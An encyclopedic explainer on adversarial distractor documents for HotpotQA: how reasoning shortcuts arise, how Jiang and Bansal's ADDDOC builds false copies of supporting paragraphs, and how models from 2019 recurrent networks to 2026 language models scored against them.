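# Adversarial distractor documents for multi-hop question answering on HotpotQA

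## What does HotpotQA test, and what is a reasoning shortcut?

HotpotQA is a dataset that tests whether a question-answering system can combine facts from more than one document. Crowd workers wrote its 112,779 questions so that answering each one takes facts from two Wikipedia articles. Researchers call this multi-hop question answering, where a hop is one step of finding a fact in a document. Adversarial distractor documents are misleading paragraphs that researchers add to a multi-hop question to find out whether a model makes all the hops or gets to the answer some other way. Jiang and Bansal (2019) introduced them for HotpotQA in *Avoiding Reasoning Shortcuts* after noticing that a reader could often find the answer by matching a few words of the question to a single sentence.

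### Building the questions

To build *HotpotQA*, Yang, Qi and colleagues (2018) started with the hyperlinks in English Wikipedia. When the opening paragraph of one article links to another article, the two are usually related, and the subject of the linked article can connect them. But many articles seem to link to countries they have little to do with, so the team used only linked pages from categories it had checked by hand. The team showed the two opening paragraphs to a worker on Amazon Mechanical Turk, who wrote a question that needed both, gave the answer, and marked the sentences that justified it. These two paragraphs are the question's supporting documents.

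Most HotpotQA questions are bridge questions. To answer Yang and colleagues' example of when the singer and songwriter of Radiohead was born, a reader has to find out that this is Thom Yorke before looking up his date of birth. Yorke is the bridge entity, the link between the two documents. The rest, about 21% of the development set by Jiang and Bansal's count, are comparison questions, such as "Did LostAlone and Guster have the same number of members?" The reader counts three members in each rock band's own article and answers yes.

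Yang and colleagues knew that a question about two things can sometimes be answered from one document. To say whether Iron Maiden or AC/DC is from the UK, a reader needs only the Iron Maiden article. They added yes/no questions partly for this reason, since saying whether the two bands are from the same country requires knowing where both are from.

A system does not get the two supporting documents by themselves. In the distractor setting it gets ten paragraphs in shuffled order, of which eight are distractor documents. Software picked the eight by TF-IDF, a measure of word similarity that gives extra weight to rare words, using the question as the search query. The distractor documents thus share vocabulary with the question. (In a separate "full wiki" setting the system has to search the opening paragraphs of all Wikipedia articles.)

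Most of the scores in the literature on shortcuts come from the 7,405 questions of the development set, which Yang and colleagues deliberately made hard. They sampled questions from their most productive question writers, and if a writer's sampled questions were overwhelmingly answerable from one paragraph, they moved all of that writer's questions into the training data. They also moved every question that their own model answered correctly with high confidence, so any shortcuts left in the development set are ones that both filters missed.

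### The Schmeichel question

One question in HotpotQA's development set asks what the International Federation of Football History & Statistics (IFFHS) voted the father of Danish goalkeeper Kasper Schmeichel to be in 1992. The reference answer is "World's Best Goalkeeper".

The intended route has two hops. Kasper Schmeichel's article names his father, Peter Schmeichel, whose own article gives the IFFHS title for 1992. *AT2PO* (Zong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows both hops in a transcript from a search agent, a language model that issues its own search queries. The agent searched for "Kasper Schmeichel father", and it searched for "Peter Schmeichel IFFHS 1992" only after it had the name.

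In the distractor setting, a reader can answer more quickly by looking for a sentence that contains the question's words "voted", "IFFHS" and "in 1992". Peter Schmeichel's article has one, which includes the phrase "World's Best Goalkeeper", and no distractor document mentions anyone else who won an IFFHS vote in 1992. The reader can copy the phrase and get full credit without identifying Kasper Schmeichel's father. Jiang and Bansal call this a reasoning shortcut, a way to reach the right answer that bypasses the first hop.

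This happens because the question writers saw only the two supporting documents. The distractor documents were added later, so the writers could not check how a question would look among all ten paragraphs. Jiang and Bansal identify two possible problems. The first is that a distractor could contain the whole answer, for instance by stating that the IFFHS gave the title to Kasper Schmeichel's father. They found no such case, because a Wikipedia article on one subject rarely goes into the details of another. The second, which they found often, is that none of the eight distractors offers a rival answer.

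Word similarity is a poor way to find rivals. *GuardRAG* (2026), which is about protecting search-based systems from planted falsehoods, also uses the Schmeichel question, along with some genuine passages on related subjects. One passage describes the IFFHS award for the World's Best Club Coach. It shares the words "voted" and "IFFHS" with the question, so a search by shared words would tend to favour it. But the award dates only from 1996, so the passage could not mislead anyone looking for 1992.

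Jiang and Bansal drew 50 bridge questions at random from the development set and found a shortcut of this kind in 26 of them. The sample is small, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 38% to 66%, and the count depends on the two researchers' judgement of what a reader could match. Even 38% would be a large share for a dataset built to require two documents. Other studies have counted one-hop questions by different methods.

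A reader can also take a shortcut without matching words. Min, Wallace and colleagues (2019), in *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning*, discuss a question that asks for the former name of the animal that a Congolese nature reserve protects. Only one of the ten paragraphs is about an animal, the bonobo, so a reader can ignore the reserve and look for a former name in that paragraph.

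Jiang and Bansal advised future question writers to keep the last part of a question vague, to leave less to match. Their good example was a question about the government position held by the woman who played Corliss Archer in a film. Min and colleagues found only one actress with a government position in the ten paragraphs supplied with that question. Vague wording had not helped, because whether a question takes two hops depends on the paragraphs around it as much as on the question.

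### Scoring an answer

HotpotQA takes its two main measures from Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *SQuAD*, an earlier dataset of questions about single Wikipedia paragraphs. Both measures ignore punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the". Exact match (EM) is 1 if the system's answer is then identical to the reference answer and 0 otherwise. F1 gives partial credit for shared words. In the formula of HotpotQA's scoring script, *hotpot evaluate v1*, precision P is the number of shared words divided by the length of the system's answer, recall R is the same number divided by the length of the reference answer, and

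F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

Suppose a system answers the Schmeichel question with "World's Best Defender". The answer is wrong, since Peter Schmeichel was never a defender, and EM is 0. But two of the three words are right, so P, R and F1 are all 2/3, or about 0.67.

A correct answer can score worse if its wording differs from the reference answer. The documentation of LlamaIndex, a software library, includes an example question about where in New York a film director is based. The system answers "Greenwich Village", while the reference answer also includes the city's name.

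| System's answer | Reference answer | EM | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| World's Best Defender (false) | World's Best Goalkeeper | 0 | 0.67 |
| IFFHS World's Best Defender (false) | World's Best Goalkeeper | 0 | 0.57 |
| Greenwich Village (true) | Greenwich Village, New York City | 0 | 0.57 |

The middle row is the answer a model gave in Jiang and Bansal's illustration after they added a misleading document. Their false answers usually share words with the true ones, and F1 gives partial credit for shared words, so they reported EM instead, while noting that F1 showed the same overall trends. EM can be too strict, as the Greenwich Village row shows, because it scores a right answer as zero if the wording differs slightly.

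Papers average these scores over all questions and usually report them out of 100. Yang and colleagues' model reached 44.4 EM and 58.3 F1 on the development set in the distractor setting. Crowd workers reached 91.4 F1 on a sample of 1,000 questions.

### The models of 2019

That model was a recurrent network, which processes text word by word and carries a running summary forward. Jiang and Bansal tested the same design. It computes a similarity score between every word of the question and every word of the ten paragraphs, and uses these scores, called "attention", to weight the parts of the text that bear on the question. It then compares the paragraphs with themselves and either picks the start and end of an answer in the text or answers "yes" or "no". Such a model would probably be prone to shortcuts, because it relies mainly on word-to-word similarity, and much of the text's similarity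 to the Schmeichel question is in one sentence.

Min and colleagues used BERT, a newer network that Google researchers published in 2018. BERT relates all the words of its input to one another at once. Its developers first trained it on a large body of ordinary text, so it has already learned a good deal about language before training on HotpotQA begins, whereas the recurrent model has to learn most of what it needs from HotpotQA's questions.

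### Testing with misleading text

The count of 26 in 50 shows that shortcuts exist, but not that models use them. Scores on the original questions don't show this either, because a system that makes both hops and a system that matches three words give the same answer. Researchers can distinguish the two by changing the text so that they give different answers.

Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, tested SQuAD models by appending one misleading sentence to the paragraph, leaving the question and the original text unchanged. In their best-known example, the question is which quarterback was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII, and the paragraph contains the answer, John Elway. After they added the sentence "Quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV," a leading model of the time changed its answer from John Elway to Jeff Dean.

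Jia and Liang used a program to produce such sentences in bulk. It swapped names, numbers and adjectives in the question for similar or opposite ones, took a false answer of the right type from a fixed list, and combined the two into a statement. Crowd workers then corrected the grammar and removed any sentence that conflicted with the true answer. For each question, Jia and Liang tried up to five sentences and kept the one that hurt the model's answer most. The average F1 of sixteen published models fell from 75.4 to 36.4.

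People's scores also fell, from 92.6 to 79.5, but much of that drop was due to ordinary carelessness, since five attempts gave them five chances to slip. When Jia and Liang instead added one sentence picked at random, people lost only 3.4 points, while the model that had wrongly answered "Jeff Dean" dropped from 80.0 to 46.9. When the four models that Jia and Liang studied most closely made errors, they took their answer from the added sentence 96.6% of the time, compared with 27.3% for people.

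The method therefore tests what a model relies on. It adds a sentence that resembles the question, but leaves the question, the true answer and the supporting evidence unchanged. If the model then takes its answer from the added sentence, it was relying heavily on that resemblance. Jia and Liang call this weakness overstability, meaning that the model treats two sentences as equivalent even though a changed name or number gives them different meanings.

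A wrong answer is evidence of a shortcut only if the added passages don't contradict the correct answer. The planted passages in *GuardRAG* deliberately contradict it. They state that the IFFHS voted Peter Schmeichel, Kasper's father, the World's Best Defender. A system could make both hops correctly using that text and still answer wrongly, so its error would show misplaced trust in a source rather than a reasoning shortcut.

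Passing an adversarial test is weaker evidence about how a model reasons than failing one, because the model may have learned the patterns of that particular test. Jia and Liang used adversarial training, retraining one model on paragraphs with misleading sentences added, and its F1 on their test rose from 34.8 to 70.4. When they moved the misleading sentence from the end of the paragraph to the start and used a new list of false answers, the retrained model's F1 was 39.2. It had apparently learned to ignore the last sentence and to reject false answers from the original list, such as "Jeff Dean".

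Multi-hop questions allow a stricter version of the test. A careful reader can immediately reject the Jeff Dean sentence because it has the wrong number and game. Jiang and Bansal could instead add a paragraph about a different person, whom the IFFHS voted World's Best Defender in 1992. That paragraph matches "voted", "IFFHS" and "1992" as well as the real one does, so the shortcut now leads to two answers. Only a reader who has connected Kasper Schmeichel to his father, Peter, can tell which is right.

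## How are the adversarial documents built, and how far did they lower scores?

Jiang and Bansal changed only the paragraphs supplied with a question, not the question or its reference answer. The new paragraphs had to keep the original answer valid, stay close to the original text, and contain no shortcut that leads to a single answer. A shortcut could still exist if it led to at least two answers, because a model using it would then have to guess.

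They applied their procedure, ADDDOC, to every question in the development set except the comparison questions. They left those out because, they argued, Wikipedia rarely has a sentence such as "Leo is one year older than Kate" that answers one directly. This reasoning is a little too generous to comparison questions, as the one about Iron Maiden and AC/DC shows.

### From a true document to a false one

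ADDDOC starts with a copy of the supporting document that contains the answer. Jiang and Bansal illustrate it with a question that asks in which city the former employer of the singer Sachin Warrier has its headquarters. Warrier's article mentions a job at Tata Consultancy Services (TCS), and the TCS article gives Mumbai as the location of its headquarters. None of the eight distractor documents contains the word "headquarter", so a reader can find Mumbai by looking for that word, without knowing who employed Warrier.

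The program first chooses a false answer using GloVe, a published table that gives each word a list of numbers (100 here) based on which words tend to occur near it. Words with similar uses have similar lists, so the nearest neighbours of a city's name tend to be other cities. For "Mumbai", the program searches the ten nearest neighbours for a word that shares no run of more than three letters with it, and finds "Delhi". The letter rule excludes variants of the same word, such as "goalkeepers" for "goalkeeper". If an answer has several words, the program changes only one, so "World's Best Goalkeeper" becomes "World's Best Defender".

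If none of the ten neighbours is suitable, the program draws a random answer from the whole development set. In one of the paper's examples, this fallback replaces Mumbai with Rome, another city. In another, it produces "defence of the Cathedral" as the title that the IFFHS gave Peter Schmeichel. A model could reject that phrase as the wrong kind of answer without making either hop. Some of the adversarial documents may therefore be much easier to dismiss than the Delhi one, but Jiang and Bansal do not report how often the program needed the fallback.

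The program then replaces the true answer with the false one throughout the copy. With only this change, the copy would place TCS's headquarters in Delhi. A reader could go from Warrier to TCS to Delhi, making both hops correctly, and the question would have two valid answers. To prevent this, the program also replaces the copy's title, and the words of that title in the text, with the title of a random article from the development set. In the example, it drew "Valencia Street Circuit", a Spanish motor-racing track.

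| | Original document | Adversarial document |
|---|---|---|
| Title | Tata Consultancy Services | Valencia Street Circuit |
| Headquarters | Mumbai, Maharashtra | Delhi, Maharashtra |
| Parent | Tata Group | Valencia Group |
| Business | Indian IT company, 46 countries | Indian IT company, 46 countries |

The new document makes no sense as a description of a racetrack, and Delhi is not in Maharashtra. But the document no longer has anything to do with Warrier's employer, so Mumbai is still the only correct answer. The recurrent model had answered "Mumbai" before, but now it answered "Delhi".

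If the copy mentions the title of the other supporting document (here, Sachin Warrier), the program replaces that title too, since it could also connect the copy to the question. If both supporting documents contain the answer, the program runs twice to make false copies of each.

A random title such as "Valencia Street Circuit" would appear nowhere else in the ten paragraphs, so a model trained on such data could learn to ignore any document whose title no other document mentions. For each adversarial document, the program therefore adds a real document that contains the same title. Jiang and Bansal found no sign that their own models had learned to do this, because models trained without the extra documents did equally well on a test that included them. They kept the step in case future models learn to do it.

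The adversarial documents do not always replace the whole name. *Interpretability and Robustness for Multi-Hop QA*, a set of lecture slides (Bansal, 2019), shows the adversarial document for the Schmeichel question. Its subject is "R. Kelly Schmeichel", a Danish former footballer whom the IFFHS voted World's Best Defender in 1992 and 1993. This answer is still false despite the shared surname, because Kasper Schmeichel's article names his father as Peter. If anything, keeping the surname improves the test, because a reader who guesses the father from the surname alone now has two candidates.

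The same slides include two of the question's original distractors. The article on Pelé mentions an IFFHS vote, but from 1999. The article on Kasper Hvidt, a Danish handball goalkeeper, mentions a 2009 vote but not the IFFHS. Each matches only part of the question, while the R. Kelly Schmeichel document matches as much of it as the true article does.

ADDDOC builds its documents by copying the supporting document, which keeps the wording around the answer that a shortcut depends on. Jia and Liang worked from the question instead. ADDDOC also needs no access to the model under test. It uses the same documents for every model and doesn't select them for the errors they cause, as Jia and Liang did in their main test.

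### Does the original answer stay valid?

Replacing the titles separates the copy from the question only if the bridge entity is the title of one of the two supporting documents. Jiang and Bansal found that it usually is. If something else connects the documents, the false answer might be valid. To check, they read 50 randomly chosen examples and found none in which a false answer contradicted the original one.

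None of the 50 sampled questions had a contradiction, but the true rate among all the altered questions could still be as high as about 6%. At that rate, a random sample of 50 would contain no contradictions about 5% of the time (0.94⁵⁰ ≈ 0.045). The model's score on the altered questions fell by far more than such a rate could explain. Contradictions would lower it by at most about 6 points, even if the model got every such question right before the change and wrong after it.

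Unlike Jia and Liang, Jiang and Bansal report no test with people, so there is no human score to compare with the drop in the models' scores. A person would probably notice that a racetrack's name is odd for an IT company, but might also lose patience with several nearly identical paragraphs.

### The four test sets

Jiang and Bansal made four altered versions of the development set, called Add4Docs-Rand, Add4Docs-Prep, Add8Docs-Rand and Add8Docs-Prep. For each supporting document that contains the answer, they added either four or eight adversarial documents. They either inserted these at random among the other paragraphs ("Rand") or put them all at the beginning ("Prep", for "prepend").

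Where the misleading text goes matters because a model can learn where it tends to be, as Jia and Liang's retrained model apparently did. In *Robust Machine Comprehension Models via Adversarial Training* (2018), Yicheng Wang and Bansal had already tested SQuAD models with the misleading sentence at the start of the paragraph and at a random position.

Each new document replaces an original distractor, so the total stays at ten. Four adversarial documents come with four title-matching documents, and together they replace all eight original distractors. On Add4Docs-Rand, a model therefore usually gets the two supporting documents, four false copies of one of them, and four real documents that the program chose for their titles. The text stays close to its original length.

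Adding eight adversarial documents would also add eight title-matching documents, and sixteen documents cannot fit into eight places. Jiang and Bansal do not explain whether they left out the title-matching documents, let the total grow beyond ten, or did something else. The same problem arises in the smaller sets when both supporting documents contain the answer, because the program then makes four copies of each.

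A public copy of the data, which another user generated with the researchers' code, does not resolve this. Its description, Hugging Face's *Adversarial-MultiHopQA*, gives no document counts, and the file list, Hugging Face's *adversarial_hotpotqa*, has a single validation file instead of four test sets. The gap has little bearing on the main results, because Jiang and Bansal report scores only on Add4Docs-Rand for models trained on the original data. They used the other three sets for models retrained on adversarial documents.

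### How far scores fell

The baseline in these tests is the recurrent network of Yang and colleagues. Jiang and Bansal trained one version only to give the answer. They trained a second with supporting-fact supervision, so it also learned to mark the sentences that justify the answer, using crowd workers' markings as training labels. Neither version saw adversarial documents in training.

| Version of the baseline | EM, original questions | EM, Add4Docs-Rand | Loss, all questions | Loss, altered questions (calculated) |
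|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 42.32 | 26.67 | 15.65 | about 20 |
| With supporting-fact supervision | 43.12 | 34.00 | 9.12 | about 11.5 |

Jiang and Bansal do not report the last column, which is calculated from their paper's figures. Comparison questions make up as much as 21% of the development set, and the model's score on them should not change because their paragraphs were left unchanged. The whole loss then comes from the remaining 79% of questions, averaging 15.65 / 0.79 ≈ 19.8 points for the first version and 9.12 / 0.79 ≈ 11.5 for the second.

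A loss of 20 points is nearly half of the first version's score, if it originally did about as well on the questions that were altered as on the whole set. That assumption is fair because Bansal reports similar scores across question types for what appears to be the second version, with 43.17 EM on bridge questions and 45.26 on comparison questions.

A model that only matched words would find five paragraphs that fit the question about equally well, the true one and its four copies. If it chose among them at random, it would keep about one in five of its correct answers. The baseline kept slightly more than half. It may have made the first hop for some questions, but it could also have kept correct answers without doing so, for instance because the false answer was of the wrong type. The answers it kept are therefore weak evidence of two-hop reasoning, though the loss is good evidence that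 it often used shortcuts.

On the original development set, models trained with and without supporting-fact supervision score less than a point apart. With the adversarial documents present, the gap is more than 7 points (p < 0.001). Jiang and Bansal think that learning to mark the evidence for both hops teaches a model to find the first one. This is plausible, but they do not report how well the model still marked the right sentences among the false copies, which would have been a more direct check.

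BERT, which is not a recurrent network, showed the same weakness. Bansal also reports a test in which it only had to pick out the two supporting documents, without answering the question. Trained on the original data, BERT found exactly the right pair for 89.44% of questions, but for only 44.67% when adversarial documents were present. The task tests the first hop fairly directly, because a false copy differs from the true document mainly in lacking a link to the other supporting document.

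### Where the wrong answers came from

Jiang and Bansal examined questions that the baseline answered correctly with the original paragraphs but got wrong on Add4Docs-Rand. In 96.3% of these failures, the new answer included text from at least one adversarial document. The results row they cite is for the version with supporting-fact supervision. Adversarial documents usually make up four of the ten paragraphs, so a model picking a paragraph at random would choose an adversarial one about 40% of the time.

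The model chooses the start and end of its answer separately, so some of its answers began in one document and ended several documents later. The figure therefore does not mean that the model copied a false answer in 96.3% of failures. An answer that spans documents gets an EM of 0 even if it contains the true answer. Part of the loss is thus due to how this model selects answers, and a model whose answers could not span documents might have lost somewhat less.

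Jiang and Bansal also examined questions that the baseline still answered correctly, and found some whose answers no adversarial document could have changed. One asks who produced the film that was Jennifer Kent's directorial debut. The article on that film, *The Babadook*, includes the producers' names and the fact that it was Kent's debut as director, so a reader needs no other document.

Suppose ADDDOC copies this article but gives false producers. If the copy still describes the film as Kent's debut, it contradicts the original and the question has two valid answers. If the copy names another director, it no longer fits the question, and a reader who looks for "Jennifer Kent" will go straight to the true article. The baseline answered correctly before and after the change. According to Screen Australia's *The Screen Guide*, the producers were Kristina Ceyton and Kristian Moliere. The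 main text of Jiang and Bansal's paper names them as "Kristina Tarbell and Kristian Corneille", which looks very much like one of ADDDOC's false answers.

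## Which models withstand the distractors?

Jiang and Bansal also tested whether models could learn to resist ADDDOC. They ran the procedure on HotpotQA's training questions and added a random 40% of the resulting examples to the ordinary training set. They then used this larger set to train both versions of the recurrent baseline and two versions of a new model designed for two hops.

| Model | EM, Add4Docs-Rand, before retraining | EM, Add4Docs-Rand, after | EM, original questions, after | Remaining gap |
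|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, answer only | 26.67 | 37.65 | 41.55 | 3.90 |
| Baseline with supporting-fact supervision | 34.00 | 44.65 | 45.12 | 0.47 |
| Two-hop model | 34.71 | 40.72 | 45.71 | 4.99 |
| Two-hop model with supporting-fact supervision | 32.30 | 46.87 | 47.08 | 0.21 |

Retraining helped all four models and, with supporting-fact supervision, nearly closed the gap between scores on the original and altered questions. In their introduction, Jiang and Bansal nevertheless describe the supervised baseline's result as "still poor" compared with its score on the original questions, and attribute this to a design unsuited to multi-hop reasoning. The half-point gap between the two scores does not support this. The description better fits the answer-only baseline, which still loses almost four points.

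Unlike Jia and Liang's retrained SQuAD model, the retrained models did not depend on the position of the misleading text. Putting the adversarial documents at the beginning changed scores by less than half a point. Increasing their number from four to eight lowered scores by 1.2 to 3.5 points.

But the same program generated the training and test documents, so the models may have learned to recognise generated text. An implausible detail, such as a racetrack that employs IT consultants, is an obvious clue. Min and colleagues found that even a model that cannot combine paragraphs recovers after retraining on misleading ones, so recovery is weak evidence of two-hop reasoning. The retrained baseline also made the same kind of error as before. In 95.4% of its failures, the answer included text from an adversarial document, compared with 96.3% before retraining.

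### A model built for two hops

The two-hop model differs from the baseline in how it compares the question with the text. Both start from word-to-word similarity scores, written M<sub>sj</sub> for question word s and text word j. At one step the baseline keeps only the highest score for each text word:

m<sub>j</sub> = max<sub>s</sub> M<sub>sj</sub>

A text word therefore gets a high score if it closely matches any word of the question. In the Schmeichel question, "voted" and "IFFHS" stand out immediately, although they matter only once the reader knows who the father is. The two-hop model uses a weighted average instead:

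m<sub>j</sub> = Σ<sub>s</sub> w<sub>s</sub> M<sub>sj</sub>

The weights w<sub>s</sub> add up to 1. A control unit, which Jiang and Bansal took from a model that answers questions about images, recalculates the weights at each hop. Ideally, it puts most of the weight on "father of Kasper Schmeichel" at the first hop and on "voted to be by the IFFHS in 1992" at the second.

Training on the final answer alone does not teach the control unit to divide the question this way, so Jiang and Bansal also trained the model to mark the bridge entity in the text after the first hop. For the question about Sachin Warrier's former employer, the model has to mark "Tata Consultancy Services" before it gives the answer, "Mumbai".

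Before retraining, the two-hop model scored 34.71 EM on the adversarial set, eight points above the answer-only baseline but only 0.71 points above the baseline with supporting-fact supervision. The two-hop model had scored higher on the original questions, at 47.68, so it lost about 13 points to the distractors, while the supervised baseline lost about 9. Adding supporting-fact supervision to the two-hop model made it slightly worse on both sets until Jiang and Bansal retrained it.

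They then removed the control unit and the bridge-entity supervision in turn to see how much each contributed.

| Version | EM, Add4Docs-Rand, before retraining | EM, Add4Docs-Rand, after |
|---|---|---|
| Full two-hop model | 34.71 | 40.72 |
| Without the control unit | 32.46 | 40.32 |
| Without bridge-entity supervision | 31.80 | 37.37 |
| Answer-only baseline | 26.67 | 37.65 |

After retraining, the control unit added only 0.4 points, while bridge-entity supervision added more than 3. Without that supervision, the two-hop model did no better than the baseline. That version also used two separate attention layers instead of two with shared settings, so the comparison does not fully isolate the effect of supervision. The two-hop design did help before retraining, when even the version without bridge-entity supervision beat the baseline by 5 points.

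The largest gains after retraining came from supporting-fact supervision, which trains models on labels marking the sentences that contain the evidence. It added 7 points to the baseline. Without these labels, the two-hop model beat the baseline by less than half as much. But the labels are expensive because people have to mark the sentences by hand.

### Models built on BERT

Later models started from higher scores, but their scores also fell on ADDDOC. DFGN, a 2019 model, reads the text with BERT and then passes information along a network that links names occurring in the same sentence. Li, Ren and colleagues (2022) found in *Ask to Understand* that its EM fell from 55.66 to 48.08 on Jiang and Bansal's data. When they also trained the model to write out the two simpler questions that make up each HotpotQA question, EM fell from 57.79 to 52.34, a loss of 5.5 points rather than 7.6.

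Ding, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Reasoning Chain Based Adversarial Attack for Multi-hop Question Answering*, report a much larger loss for DFGN under ADDDOC, from 65.3 to 38.9 EM on bridge questions. The 65.3 is probably wrong, because the paper also lists DFGN's scores on the two types of bridge question as 54.8 and 52.2. Those scores imply a loss of about 15 points rather than 26.

Ding and colleagues also devised their own attack, which changes one hop of the question and turns the result into a false statement. For a question about an island 808 nautical miles northwest of Hawaii's capital, they added a sentence about an island "southwest of the capital of Hawaii". They report that the attack lowered DFGN's score on bridge questions to 19.2 EM.

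Ding and colleagues' retraining results show how a model can learn quirks of a test instead of the skill it is meant to measure. The recurrent baseline, trained only on altered examples, scored 49.0 EM on altered questions and 41.0 on the original ones, even though added falsehoods should not make questions easier. When a question asked which of two things fits a description, the researchers always used the wrong one as the false answer. For yes/no questions, they added a positive statement if the answer was "yes" and a negative one if it was "no". A retrained model could infer the right answer from the added sentence, which may account for much of the 8-point difference.

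### Large language models and ADDDOC

The models discussed so far were all trained on HotpotQA. A large language model can instead answer from a prompt that contains the paragraphs, the question and a few worked examples. In *Seemingly Plausible Distractors in Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Bhuiya, Schlegel and Winkler (2024) tested three such models from 2023 on the first 2,000 ADDDOC examples. None lost F1. Llama-2-13B rose from 50.3 to 51.7, Llama-2-70B rose from 53.9 to 54.6, and Mixtral-8x7B stayed at 58.0.

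Bhuiya and colleagues think this is because ADDDOC's copies are isolated. A false copy about the "Valencia Street Circuit" has no link to Sachin Warrier or his employer, so a model can reject it without working out the whole chain. A model would also reject the copies if it made both hops, or if it had learned in training that TCS has its headquarters in Mumbai.

F1 also gives partial credit to a false answer that shares words with the true one, so it can understate how often models switch to false answers, and Bhuiya and colleagues do not report EM for this test. But a false answer with no shared words, such as "Delhi" instead of "Mumbai", scores zero, so F1 would probably have dropped noticeably if the three models had been as vulnerable as the 2019 baseline.

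An unchanged score also does not mean that the models combined facts reliably. Bhuiya and colleagues asked Llama-2-13B 1,000 HotpotQA questions, along with the two simpler questions behind each one. In about a fifth of the cases where it answered the full question correctly, it got at least one of the simpler questions wrong. For a quarter of all the questions, it answered both simpler ones correctly but got the full question wrong. It also answered many questions after the researchers had removed one of the supporting documents.

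### Complete false chains

Bhuiya and colleagues replace the isolated copies with a false chain that runs through two paragraphs. They change a detail in one of the two simpler questions and have GPT-4 write a paragraph for each hop of the altered question. The false chain is complete but does not fit the original question.

One HotpotQA question asks who created the 2003 remake of a 1983 vehicular combat game by Bally Midway. The game is *Spy Hunter*, and Adam Dawes made the remake. The first generated paragraph describes a 1983 vehicular combat game called *Road Blaster*, and the second credits its 2003 remake to Jonathan Fields. Together they fit every detail of the question except the developer, which is Atari instead of Bally Midway. GPT-4 answered "Adam Dawes" with the original paragraphs and "Jonathan Fields" after the researchers added the generated ones.

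| Model | Released | F1, original paragraphs | F1, with false chains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | 2023 | 45.8 | 33.8 |
| Llama-2-70B | 2023 | 67.7 | 53.2 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 2023 | 68.1 | 48.4 |
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 77.2 | 52.7 |
| GPT-4, two false paragraphs | 2023 | 87.1 | 79.9 |
| GPT-4, four false paragraphs | 2023 | 91.1 | 77.0 |

GPT-4 was the most resistant relative to its starting score, but still lost 14 points when the prompt contained four false paragraphs. The researchers tested it on only 250 questions to save money. For the two Llama models, taking the most common of several answers reduced the loss by only two or three points.

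The results only partly support the idea that ADDDOC failed because its copies were isolated. Llama-2-13B lost 15.2 points when the false paragraphs formed a chain and 7.0 when they did not, but GPT-3.5 lost slightly more when they did not. Even when all the false paragraphs addressed only the second hop, much like ADDDOC's copies, the four models other than GPT-4 lost between 7.7 and 16.1 points. The paragraphs GPT-4 wrote are also coherent, while ADDDOC's can be incoherent, such as one that places an IT company on a racetrack. This probably explains part of the difference.

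A false chain must be wrong for a reason a careful reader would accept, which is harder to guarantee than with an isolated copy. Another HotpotQA question asks how many people fit in the arena where the Lewiston Maineiacs hockey team played its home games. The false chain gives a different arena for the team's playoff games. Since teams usually play some playoff games at home, a reader could reasonably hesitate over which arena is correct. Bhuiya and colleagues found no contradictions in 100 examples with a changed name, but discarded 13 of the 132 examples with other changes.

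Bhuiya and colleagues also gave 49 questions to five people, who saw only the relevant sentences and chose from four or five options. On average the participants got 70.6% right, though for 95.9% of the questions, at least one participant was right. The study had no group that answered the same questions without the false paragraphs, so it cannot establish the researchers' conclusion that these paragraphs do not affect people.

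### Invented facts and models from 2025

A language model may already know the answer to a question based on Wikipedia. *CRiT-QA* (Yun, Kwon and Kim, July 2026) removes this advantage by combining false chains with invented facts. It starts from MuSiQue, a 2022 dataset of two- to four-hop questions built from single-hop ones. A language model replaces the answer at every hop with a fictional one and rewrites the supporting paragraphs to match. For each hop, it then writes a false chain that departs from the true chain at that hop.

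The researchers added the changes one at a time for Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model from 2025. It scored 59.08 EM with the real supporting paragraphs. Its score fell 8.2 points to 50.86 with invented facts, and another 3.1 points to 47.74 when the researchers also added distractors containing false chains. With no paragraphs it scored zero, so it could not have known the invented answers beforehand.

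In the paper's main results, however, Gemini 2.5 Pro scores only 44.27 EM on the same full test. The lower figure is probably correct, because the model scores 44.89, 45.13 and 40.74 on two-, three- and four-hop questions, and no average of these can reach 47.74. The distractors would then have lowered its score by about 6.6 points, still less than the invented facts did. Yun and colleagues report no human check of the generated chains, so some of the loss may come from faulty questions.

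The same model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, did far worse in another test on MuSiQue. Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Noise*, had a language model write a misleading passage for each question. Gemini's score fell from 87.3 to 37.4, whereas a random document lowered it only to 85.0. The scores of two other 2025 models fell less, from 80.0 to 67.2 for DeepSeek-R1-0528 and from 85.0 to 64.3 for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. Lee and colleagues removed passages that might help a model, but some of the remaining passages may contradict the true answer. If many do, the test partly measured which source a model relies on.

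Lee and colleagues also tried using reinforcement learning to make smaller models more resistant to distractors. Rewarding Qwen3-4B for both correct answers and picking out the useful information raised its average across eleven tasks with misleading passages from 24.6 to 33.4, while rewarding only correct answers raised it to 31.5. The reward for picking out useful information resembles supporting-fact supervision, but on MuSiQue the model scored lower with this extra reward (20.5) than without it (22.4).

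### Models from 2026

*REALHOP* (Tao, Yuan and colleagues, September 2026) tested three models released in 2026 on Bhuiya and colleagues' false chains. On 300 questions, each with two false paragraphs, DeepSeek V4 Flash answered 86.7% correctly, and Gemini 3.6 Flash and Qwen 3.7 Max each answered 88.3%. On a different sample of 300 ordinary HotpotQA questions, the same models scored between 80.7% and 82.3%. Because the samples are not matched, the false chains may still have lowered accuracy by a few points, but a drop as large as GPT-3.5's is very unlikely.

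Training on similar distractors could explain part of the 2026 models' improvement, if their developers used such data. *Evidence-State Rewards for Long-Context Reasoning* (2026) describes adversarial data for reinforcement learning that includes 1,000 HotpotQA questions, with generated passages that share names and relations with the true reasoning chain but lead to a wrong conclusion.

Tao and colleagues also made a harder test from MuSiQue questions, with fictional names and a competing path for every hop. In their example, Evan Hale's son wrote a manuscript held in one museum, and Hale's nephew wrote another held in a different museum. A reader who finds a manuscript and its museum must still check how the writer was related to Hale. The researchers compared models on up to 73 questions, keeping the question and supporting evidence the same each time.

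| Model | Released | Correct without competing paths | Correct with competing paths |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2024 | 68.5% | 16.4% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 2025 | 72.6% | 37.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 2026 | 94.5% | 83.6% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 2026 | 94.5% | 89.0% |
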